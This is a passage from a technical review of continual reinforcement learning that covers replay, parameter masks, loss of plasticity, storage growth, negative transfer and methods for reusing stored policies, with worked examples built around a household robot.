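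| One network, tasks in turn | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR, tasks in turn | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with a store of 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

CLEAR recovered most of the performance lost when the agent trained on tasks one after another. Replay alone produced most of the gain, and behavioral cloning added more on every task. A small replay buffer holding under 1% of the run's 900 million frames performed almost as well as the full-sized one, with slightly more forgetting. CLEAR also did much better than EWC on a sequence of Atari games. These results come from only three runs per experiment and a few tasks.

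Replay depends on which experience the store keeps. CLEAR uses reservoir sampling, which gives every stretch of past experience the same chance of staying in the store. Ordinary replay discards the oldest experience first, and in an experiment by Nolle and colleagues it only delayed forgetting. PPO lost its skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first change of task, at 500,000 steps. SAC, which learns from a store of the last million steps, kept the skill until about 1.25 million steps, by which time new experience had replaced half of the perpendicular-parking data.

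Reservoir sampling avoids that sudden loss, but each task's share of the store still shrinks as tasks are added. A store of 5 million frames holds about 500,000 per task after ten equally long tasks and 50,000 after a hundred. CLEAR also fills half of each batch with old experience, and replaying it takes computation.

Replay can preserve behaviour that has become wrong. If the owner permanently moves the mug from the kitchen to the hall, the cloning terms will keep training the robot to go to the kitchen. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that some agents may need to forget skills selectively.

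### Rehearsing with a learned model

An agent that learns a model of the world can generate its rehearsal data instead of storing it. The model predicts what will follow each action, and these predictions may stay valid when the goal changes. For example, a robot can use the same prediction of how a kitchen door opens whether it is fetching a mug or keys.

Nolle and colleagues' third agent, Drama, learned such a model and trained a PPO policy inside it. It forgot perpendicular parking as abruptly as ordinary PPO did. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the policy remained specific to its task even if what the model had learned about how the car moves was general. Drama had no mechanism for retaining either the policy or the model, so the result does not show whether a model-based agent with such a mechanism would also forget.

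*Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds one. Its method, DRAGO, keeps a single copy of the world model from the end of the last task and uses it to teach the new model:

1. A second network, the generator, produces state-action pairs that resemble those from earlier tasks.
2. The old world model predicts what would follow each pair.
3. The new world model trains on these synthetic examples together with real experience of the current task.
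4. The generator also trains on pairs from its own previous version, so that it does not forget earlier tasks.

DRAGO also has the agent explore actively to regain old knowledge. The method resembles the task rehearsal that Silver and colleagues described. Storage does not grow with the number of tasks, because a single old model represents all of them. However, each model learns partly from the previous model's output, so errors can carry over to later models with no original data to correct them. A tester should therefore check the model's predictions on real states from the earliest tasks, and test the policy separately.

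### Giving each task its own parameters

If training on the keys task cannot change the weights that the mug task uses, it cannot damage the mug skill. PackNet protects those weights within one network. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues, 2022) describes how PackNet trains the available weights on a task, prunes those that matter little, and freezes the rest. PackNet stores a mask that marks the frozen weights, then trains the unfrozen weights on the next task.

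PackNet eventually runs out of free weights. If each task froze half of the free weights, 3% would remain free after five tasks and 0.1% after ten. Later tasks might need fewer new weights because they can use the frozen ones. But they cannot change the frozen weights, so PackNet prevents both harmful and helpful backward transfer.

Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues instead leave a whole network of random weights unchanged and learn only which of its connections to switch on. For input x, a layer computes

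f(x) = (W ⊙ M) · x, with Mᵢⱼ = 1 if Sᵢⱼ > 0 and 0 otherwise.

W holds the fixed random weights, M is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. S holds one trainable score per weight. Suppose a unit has weights 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 and receives the inputs 2, 1 and 3. The mask (1, 0, 1) gives an output of 2.5, while (1, 1, 0) gives 0.5, so two tasks can get different behaviour from the same weights.

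Training adjusts only the scores. A switch between 0 and 1 gives no useful gradient, so the algorithm calculates the gradient as if the scores had acted directly. After each task, the agent stores the mask. When the task returns, it retrieves the mask and behaves exactly as before.

The agent therefore needs the identity of its current task, which the researchers supplied in these experiments. It also gains nothing from earlier tasks if it learns every mask from scratch, but it can instead combine old masks to learn a new one.

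The masks retained skills well, though their advantage over other methods varied. On six video games, independently learned masks scored a total of 12,222 on unseen levels, compared with 8,448 for CLEAR and 3,832 for online EWC. However, there were only three runs, and the 95% intervals for the masks and CLEAR overlapped. On a set of 12 CT-graph tasks, EWC with a separate output layer for each task scored 1,565, slightly higher than the masks' 1,535.

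On-off masks failed on the ten robot-arm tasks of Continual World, scoring a total of 20 compared with 247 for masks that could also scale each weight. But scaling masks need more storage. Each one holds a full number for every active connection, and can take almost as much space as a separate network. An on-off mask takes only one bit per weight, so 32 of them fit in the space of one network with 32-bit weights.

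### Finding the cause of a drop

Suppose the robot found the mug in 80% of searches before it learned to find the keys, and in 20% afterwards. The score alone does not show what went wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause. More replay will not help a robot that can still find the mug but misidentifies the current task as finding the keys.

| Possible cause | Test | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
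| Lost knowledge | Give the agent the correct task label, then let a copy relearn the task | The label does not help, and the copy learns no faster than a new agent |
| Unrecognised task | Give the label or select the old policy by hand | Performance returns at once |
| Temporary drop | Test often after the change of task | Performance recovers while the agent trains on the new task |
| Deliberate discarding | Repeat the lifetime with a higher memory limit | The skill survives |
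| Interference between tasks | Train one network on all the tasks together | Joint training does badly too |

Recognition fails most easily when two tasks look the same but require different actions. Meinert and colleagues describe how Kessler and colleagues studied this case with an agent that kept a separate output head for each policy and chose between them using the rewards it received during evaluation. If one of the heads still performs well on an old task, the agent has retained the policy, and any failure comes from choosing the wrong head. The method is therefore useful for diagnosis even if the final agent will have no separate heads. As a permanent design, it requires known task boundaries during training and a new head for every task.

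An agent can score near zero on a task and still hold knowledge that speeds up relearning. In Rolnick and colleagues' Atari experiment, the unprotected agent forgot its games badly but quickly regained its earlier performance when they returned. Comparing how fast such an agent relearns a task with how fast a new agent learns it shows how much of that knowledge remains.

A temporary drop in performance is called the stability gap. Recovery can be partial, so one agent can show both a temporary and a lasting loss. Nolle and colleagues tested their agents every 10,000 steps, or 50 times per task, which is frequent enough to distinguish the two. PPO's performance on perpendicular parking began to fall soon after the task changed, and its backward transfer of −0.904 at the end of the lifetime shows that most of the loss was lasting.

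Deliberately discarding information is a fault only if the agent should have kept it. Meinert and colleagues classify removing low-value information under a declared limit as capacity management, separate from forgetting. The builder can make these removals easy to check by having the agent record them.

Rolnick and colleagues distinguish forgetting from interference, in which tasks conflict even when the agent practises them all. Learning to drive on the left and on the right at the same time causes interference, whereas learning to drive and then not driving for years causes forgetting. In their 3D tasks, one network trained on all the tasks together did as well as separate networks, so the tasks were compatible and the losses from training on them one after another were due to forgetting. Nolle and colleagues reached the same conclusion about parking tasks. When they chose the task at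 random for each episode, every agent did about as well as when it trained on one task alone.

Bossens and Sobey report the opposite case. They trained one DQN policy on 27 versions of a cart-pole balancing task, with different masses and pole lengths, and its performance deteriorated over its lifetime. Enlarging its store from 400,000 to 2 million experiences, enough to cover 33 blocks of tasks, did not help, and neither did reservoir sampling. They conclude that one policy could not represent what all the tasks required. Missing information may also have contributed, because the policy could observe the position and motion of the cart and pole but not their masses or the pole's length. Adding those to its input would show whether it lacked capacity or information.

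Similarity between tasks is a poor guide to how much an agent will forget. The parking tasks differed only in the angle of the spaces, yet PPO lost nearly all its earlier skill. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) ran a hundred trials in which an agent learned to reach a goal on one graph and then on another. The agent stored its estimates in a table rather than a neural network. Forgetting varied greatly, and similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, however, linked similarity to the size of temporary drops in performance. A tester should therefore measure forgetting even between tasks that look almost the same.

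### Losing the ability to learn

An agent can pass every retention test by not learning anything new. Suppose the robot learns five searches to a success rate of 0.80 and then stops updating its weights. Its forgetting on those five is exactly zero, however many tasks follow. Its average success rate over all forty tasks would reveal the problem, but its average over the five it had learned would stay at 0.80.

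Loss of plasticity is harder to notice than a complete freeze because the network keeps updating its weights. Meinert and colleagues report that Dohare and colleagues (2024) found, in long experiments on supervised and reinforcement learning, that continued training on changing data can gradually cause this loss. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because it is measured by performance on new tasks.

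Continual backpropagation adds one operation to ordinary training. It estimates how useful each unit is and occasionally gives the least useful units new starting weights. This restores units that can learn something new without enlarging the network. The method does not require a signal that the task has changed.

Continual backpropagation does not protect old skills. If the robot needs a unit only for the mug, that unit may look useless during a long search for keys, and the rule may then reset it. Meinert and colleagues note that the rule is not explicitly designed to keep abilities the agent is not currently using. Anyone who adds it to an agent should therefore repeat the retention tests. Some designs instead combine a slow-learning part with a fast-learning one.

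To detect loss of plasticity, the tester has to measure learning late in the agent's life:

1. Set aside several probe tasks that the agent will not meet during its ordinary lifetime.
2. Copy the agent at different ages, for example after 5, 20 and 40 tasks.
3. Train each copy on each probe for the same number of steps, and train a new agent in the same way.
4. Compare the learning curves and discard the copies.

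If the older copies learn every probe more slowly than the younger ones, the agent is probably losing plasticity. If they are slower on only one probe, the more likely cause is misleading knowledge from a particular earlier task.

Rolnick and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by inserting a fourth task at different points in their cycle of three. CLEAR learned it equally well whenever it appeared. A version that trained only on replayed experience did worse the later the task was introduced, because the new task made up a smaller share of the stored experience. That version resisted forgetting very well, so a retention test would not have revealed this weakness.

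An agent's training history can hurt its later learning in more than one way. When Nolle and colleagues reversed the order of the parking tasks, so that the hardest one, parallel parking, came first, all three agents reached lower success on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks than agents trained on those tasks alone. The researchers suspect that parallel parking left a harmful bias. Their experiment cannot separate such a bias from a general loss of plasticity, because that would require several probes and different kinds of training history. The early-tuning tests of Mesbahi and colleagues point more directly to a loss of plasticity, because methods designed to preserve plasticity helped.

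Late-life tests can also overstate how well an agent has kept its ability to learn. An agent that receives a new head or a new network for each task may learn its fortieth task easily because those parameters are unused. The tester should therefore record how much storage the agent has added by each age.

### How storage grows with the number of tasks

Pan and colleagues treat scalability, the ability to learn many tasks with limited resources, as a third demand alongside stability and plasticity. The methods above differ widely in how well they scale. The table assumes a network with a million weights, four bytes per number and a hundred tasks.

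| Method | Approximate storage | What runs out |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 400 MB | Memory |
| EWC with separate penalties | 804 MB | Memory, and freedom to change weights |
| EWC with merged penalties | 12 MB | Freedom to change weights |
| PackNet | Up to 17 MB | Unfrozen weights |
| On-off masks over a fixed network | 17 MB | Memory, slowly |
| Replay of 5 million small greyscale images | 35 GB | Stored experience per task |

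EWC with separate penalties takes twice as much space as separate networks because, for each task, it stores an importance value and an old value for every weight. The replay figure is for images of 84 × 84 pixels, the size that Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent used. A robot that records 20 sensor readings per step would need only 400 MB for the same number of steps.

Some methods that add modules grow even faster. Progressive Networks adds a full column of units for each task and connects it to all the earlier ones, so its parameter count grows with the square of the number of tasks, as Meinert and colleagues point out. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* reduces parameter growth to linear, but the computation needed to choose an action can still grow quadratically.

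A builder can avoid growth by sharing a fixed number of policies among the tasks. Bossens and Sobey's concept of task capacity helps to choose that number. It is the average number of tasks per policy when the agent has as few policies as possible but still performs every task almost optimally:

task capacity = number of tasks / smallest sufficient number of policies.

Capacity was estimated for the 27 pole-balancing tasks without training any agent. A random policy was run on each task to measure how fast the pole was rotating just before it fell and how long it had stayed up. The tasks formed eight clusters on these measurements, which suggested eight policies and a capacity of 27 / 8, or about 3.4 tasks per policy.

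They then trained DQN agents with different numbers of policies and a fixed assignment of tasks to each. The highest possible score was 200.

| Number of policies | Average score over the lifetime | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.8 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 118.8 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 156.2 | 123.2 |
| 9 | 161.5 | 176.0 |
| 27 | 147.9 | 179.5 |

Nine policies reached nearly the same final performance as 27 and had a better lifetime average, because each policy got more training. With four or fewer policies, performance rose quickly and then declined as learning one task overwrote what had been learned on others.

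Bossens and Sobey also define an empirical capacity, based on the smallest number of policies whose lifetime average comes within 5% of that of an agent with one policy per task. By that rule four policies are enough, and the capacity is 6.75. But the four-policy agent was getting worse, and it finished more than 50 points behind the agent with one policy per task. Applying the same 5% rule to the final scores gives nine policies and a capacity of 3, close to the original estimate. The final scores are the better basis for choosing the number of policies if the agent is expected to keep running.

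Capacity depends more on how varied the tasks are than on how many there are. When Bossens and Sobey filled in the same ranges of mass and length with 125 tasks, nine policies still did well. On 18 more varied tasks similar to Pac-Man, using nine policies instead of 18 cut the lifetime reward of a DQN agent with memory from 0.309 to 0.220. They report a capacity of 2 for that agent, but the 29% loss far exceeds their 5% tolerance, which implies a capacity of 1.

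A builder can use task capacity as a starting point for setting the memory limit if a representative sample of tasks is available in advance and the agent can tell which task it faces. If future tasks may be more varied than the sample, the limit should leave some spare capacity. The trial should use a tighter limit. Meinert and colleagues recommend limits strict enough to force the agent to share, compress or discard knowledge, because a network much larger than the trial requires can hide a failure that will appear only after many more tasks.

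## Choosing which past knowledge to reuse

A robot that remembers every skill it has learned can still learn a new task more slowly than a beginner would. Suppose it can find the mug in the kitchen, find the keys in the hall and sort laundry, and its owner asks it to find a wallet. The two search skills may help, but the laundry skill probably won't. The robot has to learn which skills help from its first attempts, and the results of those attempts depend on which skills it is already reusing.

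### Why bad reuse is hard to notice

In supervised learning, reuse does not change the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, derive a limit on how badly an old predictor can do on a new classification task:

error on new task ≤ error on old task + difference in inputs + disagreement in labels.

The last term measures how much the two tasks' correct answers differ for the same input. If the terms are .05, .10 and .20, the old predictor's error on the new task is at most .35. Every training example comes with its correct answer, so if a learner starts from the wrong predictor, the first batch reveals the errors.

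The knowledge a reinforcement-learning agent reuses determines which examples it collects. Suppose a robot's owner has moved a mug from the kitchen to the hall. A new robot that chooses between the two rooms at random will find it after two searches on average. A robot that reuses "kitchen first" in 98% of its searches will need 50 on average. Until it finds the mug, it gets no reward, just as it would on a task that is simply hard. Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* that sparse rewards give little early evidence that a reused policy is doing harm. Pan and colleagues note that delayed rewards and partial observability add to the difficulty.

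### How common negative transfer is

*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) looked for negative transfer in Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks from which Continual World draws. It began with three tasks: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object past a wall, and closing a window. Agents trained from scratch learned the wall and window tasks well within 3 million steps. Agents that had first spent 3 million steps on sweeping failed completely at the wall task, whether they used SAC or PPO. The same agents did much better when they moved on to the window task.

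That recovery is good evidence that loss of plasticity isn't the whole explanation, because a network that could no longer learn should have failed at the window task too. Ahn and colleagues also checked four common indicators of lost plasticity during the wall task, and only two pointed to a loss, while the others pointed the other way. With each of four published remedies for lost plasticity, the agent still succeeded at the wall task far less often than one trained from scratch.

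A larger experiment comprised 780 lifetimes of two tasks each. The researchers picked 24 tasks that agents could learn almost perfectly from scratch and sorted them into eight groups by the first word of their names. They placed tasks from three groups, Plate, Push and Sweep, before or after tasks from every group. This gave 39 pairings, each run with ten random seeds and two algorithms, PPO and SAC. Learning the first task generally harmed learning of the second more with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, this harm was rare when either task was a Plate task. Push tasks did little harm to later tasks but were harder to learn when they came second. Sweep tasks were also harder to learn when they came second, and they harmed learning of later tasks.

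Negative transfer was rare in Continual World, but Ahn and colleagues used a different selection of tasks and trained three times as long on each. A low rate of negative transfer in one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent will avoid it in another.

Results on longer task sequences show how a retention test can miss negative transfer. The table gives results with SAC. Transfer is the agent's success rate on a task at the end of training on it, minus the success rate of an agent trained on that task from scratch. ClonEx rehearses the action probabilities of old policies, and InFeR is one of the remedies for lost plasticity.

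| Method | Transfer, easy sequence | Transfer, random | Transfer, hard | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −.10 | −.19 | −.50 | .50 |
| EWC | −.07 | −.26 | −.46 | .51 |
| ClonEx | −.06 | −.28 | −.51 | .01 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −.12 | −.23 | −.50 | .00 |
| Reset & Distill | .00 | −.01 | −.04 | .01 |

On the hard sequence, ClonEx forgot almost nothing but lost half of the success it could have had on new tasks. The researchers chose the easy sequence for its very low negative transfer and the hard one for its very high negative transfer, so the random sequence is the best guide to ordinary cases. Fine-tuning with PPO still scored −.43 on the random sequence.

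Their remedy, Reset & Distill, uses two networks:

1. Before each task, the agent gives the learning network new random weights.
2. This network learns the task alone, by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. It then acts for a while, and the agent records the situations it meets and its action probabilities.
4. A permanent network trains to match these probabilities, together with a small stored sample from every earlier task.

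Reset & Distill resets the learning network, so old knowledge can't interfere with new learning, and keeps the skills in a permanent network. But old knowledge also never speeds up new learning. The experiment was unlikely to show this drawback, because it scored agents only at the end of training and the researchers had picked tasks that agents can learn almost perfectly from scratch. For a builder, Reset & Distill is the baseline, and selective reuse has to learn faster than a reset network to improve on it.

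Ahn and colleagues tested Progress & Compress, an older design in which an adaptor feeds features from the permanent network into the learning one. With the adaptor in place, the agent still struggled on the wall task after a reset. In the conference version of the work, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2025) report that methods designed to increase positive transfer do not solve the problem either.

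### Trying stored policies and keeping those that pay

Trying an old policy is the most direct way to find out whether it helps. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006), Fernández and Veloso give the agent three choices as it acts: follow the policy it is learning, take a random action, or follow a past policy. The agent tracks the reward it gets from reusing each past policy and more often picks those that bring more reward. The method suits tasks that share the same dynamics but differ in reward.

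If "hall first" gets an average reward of .6 over ten wallet searches, "kitchen first" gets .1 over another ten and the laundry policy gets 0 over ten more, the agent will mostly explore with "hall first" and will soon drop the laundry policy. The average rewards also measure how similar each past task is to the new one, judged by how much its policy helps. *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (Fernández and Veloso, 2012) uses the same approach to learn about the structure of a whole domain.

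The weakness is the number of trials needed. Testing each of forty policies five times takes 200 searches, and if the reward is so sparse that every policy earns zero, the agent still cannot tell which is best.

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) addresses agents that have no time to learn a full policy and must reuse stored ones. The agent keeps a probability that the current task is of each known type, and a model of how well each stored policy does on each type. It tries a policy, observes the result and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

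Suppose the robot thinks the wallet is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the hall. "Kitchen first" succeeds within the time limit 90% of the time if the wallet is in the kitchen and 5% of the time if it is in the hall. After one failure, the probability of the kitchen is

(.5 × .10) / (.5 × .10 + .5 × .95) = .095.

After a single zero, the robot is nearly certain which room the wallet is in. It could conclude this only because it knew how often the policy should succeed, and it would have no such figure for an unfamiliar kind of task. The probabilities for the two rooms also have to add up to 1, so if the wallet were in the garden, the robot would still become more confident about one of the rooms, even though the wallet was in neither. A bigger library is more likely to contain a good match, and *Bayesian Policy Reuse* examines how library size also affects how quickly the agent settles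 on a policy.

### Re-evaluating old policies without trying them

If only the reward has changed, the agent can calculate how well each old policy would do. The method combines successor features with generalised policy improvement, and André Barreto and colleagues introduced the combination in 2017. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of what happens:

r = φ · w.

For the household robot, φ could record whether it has reached the mug and whether it has reached the keys, and w how much the owner values each. For every stored policy π, the agent learns the features it can expect to collect, discounted over time, if it takes action a in state s and then follows π:

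ψ^π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φₜ ], so that Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

Q is the value of the action. Because ψ does not depend on the reward weights, a new task needs only a new w. These invented figures give ψ for mug and keys as the robot stands in a doorway:

| Stored policy | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Find the mug | (.8, .1) | (.6, .1) |
| Find the keys | (.2, .5) | (.1, .7) |

Suppose the mug now holds hot tea, and the owner wants the keys and wants the robot to keep away from the mug. The weights are (−1, 1). Under the mug policy, the two turns are worth −.7 and −.5. Under the keys policy, they are worth .3 and .6. The agent takes the highest value in the table, over all actions and all stored policies, and turns right. It repeats the calculation at every step:

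π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a).

It can therefore follow one old policy through the first room and another through the second, and may do better than either policy alone.

If every value estimate is exact, this rule guarantees that the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy from every state. If the estimates are off by at most ε, its value can fall short of that policy's by at most 2ε / (1 − γ). Even small errors can make this shortfall large. With γ = .9 and ε = .05, it can reach 1.0, so the guaranteed value of turning right drops from .6 to −.4.

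The guarantee also compares the new policy only with the old ones, so the new policy may still be bad if all the old ones are bad at the new task. The stored features stay valid only while the dynamics stay the same, so waxing the floor would make them wrong. Finally, someone has to supply w, or the agent has to estimate it from rewards, which it can't do before it receives any.

*Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* transfers values between tasks using a local distance between their MDPs. The method avoids negative transfer and does not require full knowledge of either MDP. Its algorithm, Lipschitz RMax, has bounds on the experience and computation it needs.

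### Reusing parts of policies and parts of the data

A whole policy is often too large a unit to reuse. The robot's way of getting through the kitchen door may suit the wallet task even if the rest of the mug search does not. Researchers call such a reusable piece an option, a small policy that the agent can choose as if it were a single action and that runs for several steps.

In a house with 100 positions and four possible moves, the agent has 400 position-and-move pairs to learn about. If it has three options at each of six doorways and makes decisions only there, it has 18 pairs. But if it keeps the four moves and adds the options, it has more than 400, and if it drops the moves, it may be unable to reach a wallet that lies between doorways. Brunskill and Li (2014), in *PAC-Inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal analysis of how options affect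 the amount of experience an agent needs, and derived from it an algorithm that picks options to minimise the total experience needed over a lifetime. Much of the selection of what to reuse therefore happens when the agent decides which options to create.

*Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences* selects individual pieces of old experience, in four steps:

1. The agent recalculates the rewards in its stored data as if it had been doing the new task all along. This requires the new task's reward function.
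2. It trains a policy on the relabelled data before acting.
3. It collects new experience and trains a classifier to estimate c, the probability that a given transition (state, action and next state) comes from the new task.
4. It keeps an old transition only if c / (1 − c) reaches a threshold, and repeats the filtering as new data arrive.

With a threshold of 1, the agent would keep a transition with c = .6, whose ratio is 1.5, and drop one with c = .2, whose ratio is .25. Relabelling handles the change in reward, and the filter handles the change in dynamics.

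The researchers tested this on sequences of ten valve-turning tasks, with 50,000 steps per task. Starting each task with fresh weights and filtered old data gave a final success rate of .82, compared with .59 when training from scratch. When the agent also inherited the previous task's weights, the rate fell to .61. The researchers suspect that inheriting weights hurt because the valves turn in different directions. Key insertion showed the same pattern, with success rates of .87 for fresh weights and .62 for inherited ones. In a separate test, replaying old data without the filter led to a worse policy.

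The method did better when its past tasks included one similar to the new task. Its success rate on a new horizontal insertion task was .48 after one vertical task and .54 after three, but .81 after five tasks that included one horizontal insertion. On a real robot arm, the method brought objects to an average of 0.75 cm from their targets within 10,000 steps of each new task, compared with 1.83 cm when learning from scratch. The method assumes that the robot can store all its past experience, and the researchers did not try to prevent forgetting.

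### Weighting a whole library

An agent can also blend several old policies into the one it is learning. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues store each policy as a mask that selects connections in a fixed network, so the agent can combine policies simply by adding the masks' scores. Two versions of the method, Mask-LC and Mask-BLC, learn how much weight to give each mask. Mask-LC starts with equal weights for the current mask and every earlier one, while Mask-BLC starts with half the total weight on the current mask.

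Learning the weights is slow if the library is large and rewards are rare. With 27 earlier masks, Mask-LC starts by giving each mask about 4% of the weight, and it can improve on this only after the agent earns some reward. Nath and colleagues' alternative, Adaptive Mask Selection and Composition (AMSC), can set the weights before any reward arrives by measuring how similar the tasks are.

AMSC first turns recent experience into a list of numbers, a task embedding. It takes a batch of samples, each made up of a state, an action and a reward. It also has 50 reference points, drawn at random once and then fixed for life. The agent finds the cheapest way to move the reference points onto the samples and records how far, and in what direction, each point has to move:

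e = (y₁ − x₁, …, y₅₀ − x₅₀) / √50.

Here xᵣ is a reference point and yᵣ is the average position of the samples assigned to it. Two tasks that produce similar experience move the points in similar ways. Each new embedding updates a running average, so one odd batch does not dominate.

The agent then computes the cosine similarity between this average and the stored embedding of each earlier task. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the wallet task has a similarity of .90 to the keys task, .70 to the mug task and .20 to the laundry task.

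1. Standardise. The mean is .60 and the standard deviation, dividing by the number of tasks, is .294. The scores become 1.02, .34 and −1.36.
2. Apply sparsemax. This subtracts one constant from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, with the constant chosen so that the rest add up to 1. Here the constant is .18, and the weights are .84, .16 and 0.
3. Reserve a share for the current task. If the agent has selected m earlier masks, the current mask gets 1/(m + 1). With two selected, that is 1/3.
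4. Divide the remaining 2/3 among the selected masks. The keys mask gets 2/3 × .84 = .56 and the mug mask 2/3 × .16 = .11.

Before adding the masks' scores, AMSC rescales them to the same overall size, since a mask with large scores would otherwise have more influence than its weight specifies. A connection is on if its weighted sum is at least zero. Training changes only the current mask, and the agent repeats the selection as experience accumulates. At the end of the task, the agent stores the blended mask for later use.

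### What AMSC achieved

Nath and colleagues tested AMSC on two sets of tasks with sparse rewards. CT28 has four families of CT-graph tasks, at depths from 2 to 8, and the solution at each depth begins with the solution at the previous one. MG16 has four families of grid worlds with two to five rooms in a chain. Each family in both sets has its own visual code, so an agent has some highly relevant policies among many less relevant ones. Area is the average performance while learning, and forward transfer uses Continual World's formula. The figures are averages over seven lifetimes.

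| Method | CT28: area / transfer / forgetting | MG16: area / transfer / forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | .22 / .00 / .00 | .23 / .00 / .00 |
| Fine-tuning | .36 / .22 / .38 | .30 / .10 / .34 |
| Replay with reservoir sampling | .88 / .87 / .09 | .63 / .20 / .07 |
| Mask-BLC | .27 / .10 / .00 | .55 / .23 / .00 |
| MOSAIC | .81 / .79 / .00 | .29 / −.50 / .00 |
| AMSC | .94 / .94 / .00 | .73 / .54 / .00 |

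MOSAIC also selects masks by similarity, but it requires a fixed minimum similarity and then learns the weights. Storing a separate mask for each task produces the zeros for forgetting, so the area and transfer columns are more informative.

Learned weights did badly on CT28 because an agent cannot learn its weights if it never reaches the reward. Mask-LC scored an area of zero on ten of the 28 tasks, all at depth 5 or more, while AMSC scored between .56 and 1.00 on the same ten.

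AMSC has a smaller advantage over replay. On CT28, its area was not statistically significantly different from that of reservoir replay, and a replay method that favours surprising experience did slightly better than AMSC, at .96, though it forgot far more. The MG16 result depends on the number of samples in each embedding. The reported .73 and .54 used 1,024 samples. The figures were .62 and .43 with 512 samples, and .63 and .30 with 2,048. Nath and colleagues do not document how they chose 1,024, so a tester should rerun AMSC on fresh lifetimes with this number fixed in advance.

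They also removed or replaced one component at a time:

| Version | CT28: area / transfer | MG16: area / transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Full AMSC | .94 / .94 | .73 / .54 |
| Random sources, same number and weights | .35 / .13 | .36 / .08 |
| Most similar source only | .88 / .86 | .63 / .39 |
| Equal weights for selected sources | .90 / .88 | .61 / .41 |
| Learned weights for selected sources | .92 / .91 | .60 / .33 |
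| First selection kept throughout | .87 / .85 | .63 / .42 |
| No rescaling of masks | .89 / .86 | .59 / .21 |

Choosing the right sources matters more than weighting them by similarity. On CT28, once the agent had the right sources, equal weights did nearly as well as similarity-based weights, and the difference was not significant.

AMSC's selections were mostly good. Nath and colleagues separately measured how much each earlier policy helped on each later task. Similarity correlated with this benefit at .67 on CT28 and .48 on MG16. AMSC's first selection for a task included the most helpful available source 98% of the time on CT28 and 84% on MG16, compared with 47% and 41% for random selections of the same size. However, each measured benefit comes from a single training run of the old policy.

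How the agent stores masks affects how well it can reuse them. One bit per connection is enough to reproduce an old skill, but storing only that bit cut AMSC's CT28 area from .94 to .75, because blending masks also depends on which connections were nearly switched the other way. A format with three values (on, off and undecided) kept the area at .94 and took a sixteenth of the original space, but forgetting worsened by .04.

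### Where similarity was not enough

On the ten robot-arm tasks of Continual World, AMSC did worse than Mask-BLC, which uses learned weights. AMSC had an area of .48 and a forward transfer of −1.21, compared with .53 and .12 for Mask-BLC.

Nath and colleagues suspect that the problem is using one set of weights for the whole network. Mask-BLC, which learned different weights for each layer, gave the current mask an average of about 87% of the weight in the middle layers but 1% in the layer that outputs the action. A single similarity score for each pair of tasks cannot vary the weights by layer in this way.

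The transfer score exaggerates the problem, though. AMSC scored −1.62 on the first task, when it had nothing to reuse, so some of the deficit must come from how it learns and not from what it selects. It also scored −3.27 on closing a tap and −4.67 on pressing a handle, although it averaged 95% success on both. Agents trained from scratch did even better on these two tasks, and the formula is unstable on tasks that easy. AMSC's average area was higher than the .41 of agents trained from scratch. AMSC and Mask-BLC differed significantly in transfer but not in area.

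### How a bad selection shows in the data

The clearest fault in the robot-arm results is excessive reuse. On the last task, unplugging a peg, AMSC gave old masks 78% of the weight, while Mask-BLC gave them 46%. AMSC's average success was .63, compared with .92 for Mask-BLC, which did better in all seven lifetimes. AMSC's formula makes this fault more likely as the library grows, because each additional source reduces the current mask's share, which is only a fifth with four sources. An agent that starts well and then levels off below an agent trained from scratch may be reusing too much. Repeating the task with the same sources at half the weight will confirm this if final performance rises.

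A different pattern appears when two tasks look alike but reward opposite behaviour. In AMSC's embedding, the reward is one number beside many that describe the state and action. Suppose it accounts for 1% of an embedding's squared length, and two tasks match in everything except that their rewards have opposite signs. Their cosine similarity is

(.99 − .01) / (.99 + .01) = .98.

If a new task resembles an old one but has the opposite reward, the agent would confidently pick the old policy and do the wrong thing. In the data, similarity stays high while the agent earns less than a random policy would, or nothing if the reward is sparse. The fix is to check rewards separately from similarity. Successor features do this by design, and MOSAIC reuses a policy only if that policy earned more on its own task than the agent is now earning. However, MOSAIC's check would miss the opposite-reward case,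 because the old policy may have done very well on the old task.

An agent can also choose correctly but too late. Its final weights and performance then look fine, and the delay shows only in the early part of the learning curve. Over the first 20% of each CT28 task, AMSC's average area under the learning curve was .86 and MOSAIC's was .35, a much wider gap than over the whole task. AMSC earned its first reward after about 2,300 steps and MOSAIC after 5,800. Within AMSC, selecting sources every ten training rounds instead of every round, in a task of 100 rounds, reduced the area from .94 to .83. Testers should therefore log the weights over time and compare when the best source gets most of the weight with when performance rises.

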